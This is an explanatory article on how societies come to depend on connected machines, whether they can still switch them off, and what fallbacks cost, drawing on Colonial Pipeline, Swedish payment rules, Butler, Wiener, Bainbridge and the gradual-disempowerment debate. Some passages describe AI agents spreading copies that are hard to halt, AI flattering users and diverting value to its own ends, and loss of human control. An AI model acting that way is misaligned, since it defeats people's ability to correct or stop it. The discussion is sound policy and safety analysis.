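# Dependence on connected machines, and whether societies should keep the ability to switch them off

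## What it means to depend on a machine and to be able to switch it off

Societies run payments, power, medicine, transport and office work on connected machines, which are devices or software services that need a network, and usually a remote operator, to do their job. Societies are also giving a growing share of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Dependence on a connected machine is how much a person or society loses, and for how long, when the machine stops working. Researchers, central banks, companies and legislators disagree about how much dependence is safe, whether people could still stop a system that became dangerous, and how much human work machines should take over.

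### What a card payment needs

A supermarket card terminal is a connected machine that needs electricity, a telecommunications line and the services of several companies. *Our payment system*, a guide from New Zealand's competition regulator, the Commerce Commission, lists these companies. The issuer, the customer's bank, approves the payment. The acquirer receives the money for the shop. A processor carries the information between the two, a switch routes it to the right place, and another firm supplies the terminal. Two firms operate New Zealand's main switches. Each company also relies on its own software, data centres and suppliers.

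If one of these companies fails and has not prepared for it, the whole purchase can fail, according to Finance Finland, the Finnish financial industry's association. Even preparation does not always work. Visa had two data centres, each able to process all its European transactions. In June 2018 a component in a network switch at the main site partly failed, which delayed the second site in taking over, and the disruption lasted ten hours, according to Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause*. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault stops many systems at once because they share a component or supplier.

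People can use a machine heavily without depending on it heavily. A shop that takes cards all day but keeps a cash drawer, and whose customers carry banknotes, loses little in a card outage. Cash is its fallback, meaning another way to deliver an essential service when the usual system is off, with the people, parts and practice to run it. Since 1 July 2026, most adult cardholders in Sweden have had a further fallback, which lets them buy food, medicines and fuel by card during data outages of up to seven days. *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains that the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, the chip approves the purchase itself up to a certain amount, and the terminal stores the transaction until the connection returns. This does not work if the shop's terminal has no power.

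Some fallbacks share a weakness with the system they are meant to replace. In the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), small businesses name cash and the mobile payment service Swish as their most common fallbacks for an internet failure, but Swish also needs some form of internet connection. Shops and households can get out of the habit of handling cash. The Riksbank therefore advises households to pay with cash regularly, so that the cash system still works in a crisis.

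Deskilling is the loss of skills that people no longer practise because a machine does the task. It affects reversibility, which is whether people can in practice take back a task they have handed to machines. A hospital may have the right to return to paper records but no longer have enough staff who know how to run a ward on them.

### Four meanings of "we can switch it off"

A kill switch is a technical or legal means of stopping a system quickly. Kill switches are fairly common on factory floors, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out, and there the idea is simple: a worker sees the danger, presses the button, and the plant loses some production. With a networked service, "we can switch it off" may mean any of four things:

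- someone can physically stop the system
- someone has the legal authority to stop it
- the order would take effect in time
- people can bear the result.

Physical control depends on where the system runs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, rather than only giving answers. Whoever deployed one can stop it by cutting off its computing power, the computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot told the AFP news agency in a report NDTV published as *Can We Shut Down AI?*. If the agent had released a program that copies itself, someone would have to stop every copy, device by device. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between AI systems that run only in data centres, which are relatively straightforward to shut down, and one that has spread across personal computers, which would be much harder.

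Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are harder still to switch off because they are easy to copy. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted.

A technician who can shut down a service may not have the legal authority to do so, and a government that has the authority may not have access to the machines. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require developers to shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage.

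A shutdown must also come in time to prevent harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and intervene. Automatic limits can shorten this sequence by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. However, once other people or machines have acted on a system's output, stopping the system prevents further damage but does not undo earlier damage.

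Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, had the physical control, authority and speed to shut down its pipeline when it needed to. Just before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network, where criminals had encrypted its systems. A control-centre supervisor ordered a shutdown to keep the malware from reaching the computers that run the pipeline. According to written testimony to Congress by Joseph Blount, the chief executive, staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were down.

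The company could stop the pipeline in fifteen minutes, but its customers could not easily do without it for the next five days. S&P Global (2021) reported that shortages and panic buying left close to half or more of the filling stations in North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia without fuel. Blount decided on the first evening to negotiate with the criminals, and the company paid $4.4 million the next day. He told senators that he wanted every available tool for a quick restart, and that his first worry had been ambulances and other emergency services (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He also told them that the whole pipeline had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

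The East Coast got through the five-day shutdown, but how well people can bear one depends on how long it lasts and what they have to fall back on. Colonial had kept the pipeline under pressure, with staff reading gauges by hand in the field, so that it could restart sooner, but its customers had far less to fall back on.

An operator can use a drill to test most of its ability to stop a system, including how long the shutdown takes and who may order it. The effects on people outside the company are harder to test, and they change without any decision by the operator as customers give up their alternatives one by one. An organisation can therefore keep its legal authority and physical access while intervention grows harder, a possibility that Sienicki and Sienicki raise for AI in finance, medicine and logistics.

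People with the power to stop a system might leave it running for reasons besides disruption to services. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a company may need the revenue, that powerful investors may resist, and that decision-makers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong.

### The switch-off threshold

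How certain must people be of a danger before they stop a system? Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm from leaving the system on, and C the cost of stopping it. Suppose that stopping prevents the harm. Leaving the system on then costs pH on average, and stopping it costs C whether or not the danger was real. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

pH > C, that is, when p > C/H.

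The switch-off threshold, C/H, is the probability of serious harm above which stopping a system is expected to do less damage than leaving it running. Suppose, for illustration, that H, the serious harm, is 1,000 in some unit. If C, the damage from stopping, is 10, a risk above 1% justifies stopping. If society relies on the system so heavily that C is 500, people should wait until the risk exceeds 50%, even though the harm they face is the same.

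Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the rule's use in weather forecasting to the early twentieth century and gives ratios from later studies of real decisions. The ratio for gritting winter roads is 0.125, so a road authority should send out the lorries when the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. The ratio for growers drying raisins outdoors is 0.03. *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes a threshold. The threshold is calculated partly from the effect of treatment on a patient who turns out to be healthy.

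Shutting down over a false alarm is therefore not always a mistake. Colonial did not know for days whether the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, and a month later its investigators had still found no evidence that they had. The supervisor had to decide whether to order the shutdown based on what was known at five in the morning.

The simple formula applies only if stopping the machine prevents all of the harm. Stopping it may prevent only part of the harm if copies keep running or the damage is already spreading. If it prevents half, the threshold doubles. The figures below are again invented, with H set at 1,000.

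| Cost of stopping (C) | Threshold if stopping prevents all the harm | Threshold if stopping prevents half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 100%, so stopping never pays |

The table also shows why a fallback helps. Dependence raises C, the loss from stopping, and a fallback lowers it. A fallback that cuts C from 500 to 50 lowers the threshold from 50% to 5%. A narrower order can also lower C. Barnett would prefer a regime that forbids training more dangerous models but lets existing ones keep running, partly because people would lose less.

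Dependence can also raise H, the harm that stopping the system would prevent, because a faulty or hostile system does more harm the further it reaches. If H and C, the losses from stopping it, both double, the threshold doesn't change. It rises only if C grows faster than H. People will still disagree about particular cases because the ratio of C to H differs for each user. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can pay for a wide range of AI models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. The person who orders a shutdown may also bear much of C, while strangers suffer most of H.

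Richardson acknowledges that the model needs costs and losses in numbers and assumes a user who cares only about the average over many occasions. A road authority faces many cold nights, so its errors can even out. A society deciding once about a catastrophe can't rely on that, which is a reason to switch off at a lower probability than C/H, unless the shutdown might itself be catastrophic. The probability is also much harder to estimate. Forecasters can check theirs against past weather, but Barnett points out that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a particular AI system is capable enough to set off a dangerous chain of AI development without human help. The threshold is still useful for identifying where people disagree about switching off, since two people who agree on the danger may differ only over C.

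### The main positions

People who fear dependence expect C to rise through many decisions that are each sensible on their own, until going back is practically impossible, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns. Some of them fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in these areas, without any sudden takeover.

Advocates of fallbacks think societies can use the machines and keep C low, as long as they pay for staff, spare parts and practice that will seem wasteful in most years.

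Others accept dependence as normal in modern life. In Stanford eCorner's *Human Relationships with Tech and AI* (2023), the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng said that people would die if the internet shut down, but that relying on technology is fine as long as the supply stays reliable, much as most people rely on farms for food.

A fourth group would limit how much work machines take over, to protect human skills, people's say in how things run, and the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for work). Their opponents would automate as much as possible, because they expect large gains in wealth, health and free time and count every delay as a loss.

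Evidence could settle part of the debate over whether societies should keep the ability to switch off connected machines. Do people keep a skill when a machine does the task for them, and if they lose it, how fast can they relearn it? When networked systems have failed, how long did the failure last, and did the fallback work? Would a government's order to shut down an AI system reach every copy? What happens to a country when a foreign company or state can switch off the machines that country depends on? Can one society rely less on automation if its competitors don't?

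## The fear that dependence will take away the choice to stop

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines about five hundred years before the narrator arrives. They had read a book that urged them to act while they still could. Its unnamed author fears how fast machines are changing, and how much people already suffer when they try to do without them, though he does not fear any machine that exists yet.

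His main example is steam. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so taking it away would leave people worse off than before they had it, as if their numbers had suddenly doubled with no extra food. If every machine vanished, along with all knowledge of how to build one, he thinks humanity would die out in six weeks. He therefore wants people to destroy only the machines they can do without, and to do it soon, because waiting will make the problem worse. In terms of the switch-off threshold, he expects C, the cost of stopping, to keep rising.

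Butler's character also describes an engine driver who can stop his train at any time but has little freedom to do so. He stops only where other people have decided he should, or when something blocks the line, because his food and warmth depend on the job. The character argues that whole societies are in a similar position, since one that neglects its machines falls behind its competitors. He also expects no obvious moment to object, because the change is gradual and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money.

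The people of Erewhon do stop, by destroying every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after years of argument over a mangle that washerwomen use. Civil war is said to have killed half the population, and the opponents of machinery fought it with the newest weapons they could invent. Butler also gives the defenders of machines a reply, in which a second writer calls tools extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. The novel is a satire and not a reliable prediction. Readers remember the idea of machines coming alive, but the novel's argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

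In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people have kept no alternative to the Machine. They live underground, each in a single room, and it supplies their air, light, food, medicine and conversation. Few want to visit the surface, so the authorities abolish the respirators needed to breathe there, and the public sees this as progress.

The Machine then fails in stages. Gasping noises spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, and the bath water begins to stink. People complain about each fault, then get used to it. One night the beds fail to appear all over the world. People complain more loudly, but they learn to do without beds too. The light dims and the air turns foul. Without warning, the communication system breaks down everywhere. The hum that everyone has heard since birth stops, and the shock of silence kills thousands. Then the last of the light and air goes.

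The Machine normally repairs itself through a Mending Apparatus, so nobody can repair it now that the apparatus has also broken. The engineers who understood the whole system died long ago. They left full instructions, but each of their successors learned only a part. The committee in charge of repairs tells people who complain that it will forward their complaints to a Central Committee, which accepts none directly. Near the end, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France.

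Forster makes the outcome far worse by assuming that one machine does everything for everyone. Real societies use many systems with different owners, and most faults stay within one of them. The broken Mending Apparatus has closer real parallels, such as engineers who need telephones to restore a power grid when the telephone network itself needs power.

### Machines that act before people understand them

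Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought Butler's danger had come closer because machines could now learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the common belief that people can always interrupt a machine because people made it. He accepts that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But machines work faster than people, so that understanding may come long after the machine has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car.

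Learning machines make the problem worse, because their designers lose track of how the machines reach their conclusions. As evidence, Wiener cited a draughts-playing program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. The operator of such a machine may have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared these operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense their body's position.

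People can fail to stop a machine in time even when it is slow enough for them to step in. Wiener also imagines a factory set to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt over unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have stopped the factory on any day, but the owner had given it the wrong goal and noticed too late.

Wiener's problem and Butler's make each other worse. If dependence means people need stronger evidence before they switch a machine off, a fast machine gives them less time to gather it. Automatic limits can help with speed, but they help less when the goal is wrong, because the machine may be working exactly as its designers intended.

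### Would turning the machines off be suicide?

The bluntest version of the fear comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Kaczynski in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*. He despised the bombings and was uneasy to find that he shared Kaczynski's concern, according to Afflictor's *A Bomb Is Blown Up Only Once*.

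Kaczynski did not expect machines to seize power. He expected people to drift into depending on them until they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. His argument has four steps:

1. People let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results.
2. The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. People then depend on the machines so much that turning them off would amount to suicide.
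4. People therefore cannot turn them off, and the machines are in effective control.

People tend to let machines make the decisions that machines make better, but nothing forces them to hand over every one. A reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future* criticises technological determinism, the belief that technology's own logic decides where society goes. Institutions also shape what people do with technology, as Sweden's offline card payments show. Still, a rarely used fallback costs money, so the pressure to drop it continues.

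The claim about complexity is partly true already. No one person understands the whole payment system, but each part has specialists who understand it, and together they can usually repair it. That arrangement fails when the specialists disappear or can no longer reach one another, as in Forster's story. It would also fail if AI systems ran the parts and no person had kept up with how they worked. Kaczynski's argument would still hold if people could understand the decisions but were too slow to intervene, as in Wiener's example of the car.

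The weakest step in Kaczynski's argument is the claim that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The five-day shutdown of the Colonial pipeline caused shortages but no collapse. Andrew Ng expects that people would die if the internet shut down, but that is still far from everyone dying. Butler's character is more careful than Kaczynski because he distinguishes the machines people could give up from those they could not.

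If stopping really would kill everyone, the harm from stopping, C, would be at least as large as any harm it could prevent, H. The switch-off threshold, C/H, would then be at least 1, and no danger, however probable, would justify stopping. Kaczynski gives no reason to think that C must get that high. The claim that C rises as dependence grows is easier to defend.

The last step doesn't follow from the others either. People who can't switch off a machine have lost some control, but that doesn't mean the machine has gained it. A town can't do without its water supply, for example, but isn't governed by it. Kaczynski himself also describes another possibility, in which people keep control of the machines but only a small elite controls the large systems.

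### Losing influence without a takeover

Kaczynski says little about how a society that still has laws, markets and elections would drift into this position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, gives a detailed account. It examines what could go wrong even if AI only improves and spreads gradually, whereas most work on catastrophic risk from AI considers people who misuse it or AI systems that suddenly act to take power.

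The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A company that needs staff must offer pay and conditions that staff will accept. A government that needs taxes and soldiers has reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. People influence institutions visibly by voting and buying, but they also have influence through their work, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders. Culture is limited in a similar way, since beliefs that left their followers dead or unable to work would lose out to others.

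If AI can do the work, institutions have less reason to look after people. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm that keeps people in jobs AI does better and more cheaply will lose customers to firms that don't. Adding AI is also much easier than adding people, since a company can copy a trained system almost at once, while a new doctor needs years of training. Students and employers who think AI will soon do a job spend less on training people for it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI the better choice sooner. Any skills that workers lose through lack of practice would have the same effect.

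People have a lot of economic influence to lose. In the United States, pay for work makes up more than half of national income, and household spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of the economy. If wages disappeared, people could spend only what they received from property or the state. AI could also produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would need its taxpayers less, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. AI could also take over much of the work of drafting laws, administration and policing.

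These losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that favour more AI. A public that comes to see human oversight as a waste of money will elect politicians who remove it. A government could in principle correct the economic loss by taxing AI and giving the money to citizens, but by then citizens may have little power to make it do so. One co-author later wrote that the worst danger was that people might come to believe in handing AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. The co-author considered this worse than failing to get a universal basic income.

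Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose a population of constant size receives all 100 units of an economy's income. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people receive 200, they are on average twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%, which is relative disempowerment. If their income instead falls to 20 units, they may be unable to meet their basic needs, which would be absolute disempowerment.

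Relative disempowerment could be enough to take away the choice to stop. Citizens might live well and still have the legal right to shut down an AI system, while the companies, officials and media that would have to act on that right all relied on the system. A sceptic can reply that democracies already have such limits, since a majority that wants a company to turn off a data centre can't simply order it to: the law protects the company and sets procedures that take time. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument have to show that AI would make these limits much tighter, and so far they have relied more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements.

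In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar process, which they call erosion of control. People give AI more of the work of running an organisation, the organisation becomes faster and more complicated, and people then depend on AI even more to keep up with it. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless expect successful adoption of AI to help determine how strong a country is, and they consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to its military. They say that technical fixes alone won't keep military command under meaningful human control. They fear losing control and still recommend adoption, which is a sign of how strong the competitive pressure is.

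### Does the danger depend on misaligned AI?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues other aims. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, and as something humans would be unlikely to survive for long. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. Several of the paper's authors replied to him online.

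Much of the disagreement is about money. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that somebody will own the AI systems and receive the income they produce. People could also have AI invest that income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among ever more copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. He thinks the result would be extreme inequality among people, but that people would still own the economy.

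Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both rely on the state, so people without wages would depend on it more. It is also hard to choose investments that will keep their value while technology is transforming the economy. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. A co-author pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because full automation would remove the option of falling back on wages.

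The same co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader objected that the rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson thought the point supported his view, because wealth would go to the people who were allowed to invest.

Owning or ruling something does not guarantee control over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in taxation and could spend the money themselves. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in it. David Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author, told Wiblin in a podcast interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

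Another reader pointed out that kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and revolutionaries in France executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual loss. The example still shows that a title can remain after its power is gone, but it is weaker evidence that the holder won't notice the loss.

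The two sides disagree about culture in a similar way. Davidson expects people with money to pay for culture that is good for them, and others to copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit answered that culture also shapes what people want to buy. He pointed to people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power who influence right-wing political debate in the United States through anonymous accounts. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that make the culture. A co-author still worried that the owners might be companies competing to produce whatever attracts the most clicks.

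The hardest part of the argument to defend is that even the most powerful people would lose control. Davidson asks why the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would let this happen, if aligned AI could warn them and help them reach an agreement. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions that fully, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. If a government's AI is aligned with the government as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it is aligned with the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asks why leaders in the first case would not see their loss of control coming and change the AI's goals.

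A co-author suggested that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for their AI taking over afterwards. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson still sees this as a misalignment problem, because a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that kept serving the leader's interests. He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be a good outcome, whereas Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat it as a loss.

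Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that do not seek power but serve their users imperfectly. In his scenario, users prefer systems that flatter them, and companies stop offering ones that report unwelcome facts. People who worry about the trend use AI less and fall behind. Governments can't make binding agreements, because no country will let a rival inspect its AI closely enough to check that it will keep a promise. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends.

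He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guessed that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a rough personal judgement after a couple of days' thought, and the paper gives no alternative estimate.

Davidson argues that a gradual danger gives people time to see it and respond, with AI to help them, so much of the work can wait. Butler's character would answer that people become more dependent while they wait, which makes it harder to stop. Waiting is reasonable for systems where people keep their alternatives, but risky for those where the difficulty of stopping grows faster than the evidence of harm.

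At the end of the exchange, the two sides still disagree about how much alignment would be enough. Kulveit holds that people could gradually lose control even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He concedes that the danger would go away if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection. Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, even if AI meets only the more modest standard. One co-author still worries that safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors won't use it, even when they know how to build it. Davidson agrees that competition could push people to hand over control to misaligned AI, and that most people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it.

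## The case for keeping human-run fallbacks

Butler's character wanted people to give up machines while they still could. Advocates of fallbacks propose a less drastic way to keep that choice open, which is to let machines run an essential service as long as people can still deliver it another way, even if more slowly or to fewer customers. Society then has the machines' benefits in ordinary years and can switch them off in a bad one without losing the service entirely.

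A human-run fallback needs people who can run it, but automation takes away their practice. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and anyone who wants to rely on human operators has to address it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a task because they think human operators are unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge pointed out that operators still have to do the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. In an industrial plant or an aircraft cockpit, these tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. Automation removes the easy daily work that gave operators practice for the hard parts of the job.

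Operators need practice to control a plant well by hand. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Operators who have spent years watching a computer make these adjustments may control the plant like beginners when they have to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, so the plant needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than average.

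Operators also lose knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

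Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people lost focus within about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

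Some computers make decisions that people could not make as well. They work faster and weigh more factors, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. Operators can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear when that judgement should overrule the computer.

Bainbridge still thought machines should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in the air, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. People can do this if they have several minutes to work out what is happening, but a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build a plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

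To maintain skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. A company that rejects this idea should provide simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general ways of solving problems.

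Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work.

Written procedures can't cover every situation, so companies rely on operators to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument to training, procedures and design in general. Few of engineers' solutions would work without the variability of human performance, though engineers tend to treat it as a fault to remove or control. A company's fallback therefore needs people who can depart from the plan as well as follow it.

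### What each kind of fallback needs

The most direct fallback is manual operation, in which people do the machine's task themselves. It requires enough skilled staff and equipment they can operate by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), cyber security guidance for companies that run essential services, warns that disconnecting a vital system breaks business processes. Staff will probably have to take over the exchanges that used to happen automatically between that system and those connected to it. A power company might be able to run its network manually but lack the people to handle the messages its computers normally exchange with other utilities.

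A standby system from another supplier relies less on manual skill than a human-run fallback does. It can also survive a software fault that would disable two copies of the same product. But it needs up-to-date data, staff who know how to use it, and a reliable way of switching over. In Visa's 2018 outage, the second data centre was slow to take over.

An operator can also provide a reduced service, which takes fewer people and less equipment than a full one, but someone has to decide beforehand who will get it. A later guide in the same series, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), tells operators to identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and to set a target for what they need, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Nick Andersen, acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure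 Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that energy and transport companies can choose to supply one customer over another, but that water systems are not designed to do this.

Paper and cash can work without electricity, but only if people have them to hand and know what to do with them. A hospital needs printed forms and people to carry them between wards. Shops need change and a place to deposit their takings. Emergency plans also need paper copies, because nobody can open a plan stored only on the failed network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping incident plans offline or on paper, according to SC Media UK.

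### Parts that a system and its fallback share

A fallback gives little protection against a fault that also disables it. Suppose a payment system is down one day in 100, and so is its fallback. If the failures are unrelated, both will be down together about one day in 10,000. But if a fifth of each system's failures come from a shared power supply, both will be down together at least one day in 500, which is 20 times as often, even though neither system is less reliable on its own.

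Shared parts can be hard to see. The Australian Signals Directorate lists some that commonly link the computers controlling physical equipment to a company's other systems, including network switches, storage, backup services, the directory that checks who may log in, and the source of the correct time. A control system can have its own building and staff and still stop working because it can't reach the office server that checks passwords. The Directorate says that truly separate systems must share no active equipment, and that nobody should be able to control their backup generators from a less critical network.

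Two companies might sell competing AI services built on the same underlying model, so a customer who switched from one to the other would still be exposed to any fault in that model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

Fallback plans that would work for one company may fail when many companies need them at once. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same equipment vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. If ten companies all count on the same repair contractor, their combined fallback is much weaker than their plans suggest.

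### What a fallback is worth

The switch-off threshold gives a way to value a fallback. Suppose again that leaving a dangerous system on would cause a harm, H, of 1,000, and that stopping it would prevent all of this. An alarm sounds. Alarms of this kind are right 20% of the time, so leaving the system on has an expected loss of

0.2 × 1,000 = 200.

If stopping costs 500, people should ignore the alarm and accept the expected loss of 200. If a fallback cuts the cost of stopping to 100, they should stop instead, which saves 100 per alarm. These shutdowns are worth it even though four out of five will turn out to be unnecessary.

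| Fallback | Expected loss if the system stays on | Loss if people stop it | Cheaper choice | Saving from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 500 | Leave it on | None |
| Partial | 200 | 250 | Leave it on | 0 |
| Good | 200 | 100 | Stop it | 100 |

The partial fallback halves the loss from stopping but saves nothing here, because 250 is still more than 200. It would help if the alarm were more reliable. It would also help in an accidental outage, where any reduction in the loss counts: the partial fallback saves 250 and the good one 400. Someone deciding whether to pay for a fallback should therefore count both the better decisions about alarms and the smaller losses from accidents.

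### Why companies spend too little

A company that runs an essential service usually bears only part of the loss when the service stops. Suppose an accidental outage costs society 500. The company bears 50 of that in lost sales and repairs, and its customers and their customers bear the rest. Trained standby staff would cut these losses by four fifths, so each outage would cost society 100, including 10 for the company.

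If there is one outage every ten years, the staff save society an average of 40 a year and the company 4. If employing them costs 15 a year, society would gain 25 overall, but the company would lose 11. A company that looks only at its own accounts won't employ them, even if its managers understand the risk perfectly.

Companies gain little by paying for a good fallback, because customers who might pay extra for a more resilient service find it hard to tell a good fallback from a bad one until they need it. A rival without standby staff can also charge less. Rohde (2026) similarly argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that markets reward quick savings more reliably than spending on apprenticeships or spare capacity, so a company that replaces workers with AI may keep up its output while losing the people who could help it recover from a failure. Rohde draws together other people's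 research and does not measure how large the effect is.

How much a company underinvests in fallbacks depends on its share of the loss when its machines stop. A factory that bears nearly all the cost of its own stoppages has good reason to pay for a fallback even if no law requires it. The case for government action is strongest where most of the loss falls on other people. Governments can then require a fallback, help pay for one, or make companies liable for more of the damage.

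### Rules and advice in force in 2026

Sweden has used both law and agreement to protect payments. Since 1 July 2026, a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* has required food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with certain exceptions. Before then, they could in principle refuse cash, even though it is legal tender, because Swedish businesses are generally free to choose how customers pay. The Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that most other businesses, such as restaurants, can still refuse it.

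The law also requires banks to give consumers enough places to deposit cash throughout the country, and businesses must have access to services for getting change and depositing their takings. The Riksbank recommends that each adult keep 1,000 kronor (about €93) at home, enough for a week's essentials, according to RTÉ.

Sweden's offline card payments are based on an agreement that banks, card networks, payment companies and retailers reached with the central bank, the Riksbank, in October 2025. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) reports that seven card issuers had joined by the launch and that the bank was encouraging others to follow. Drivers can use the system only at staffed petrol stations. The Riksbank advises people who normally pay by phone to keep their physical card within reach. It is also investigating whether Swish could work offline.

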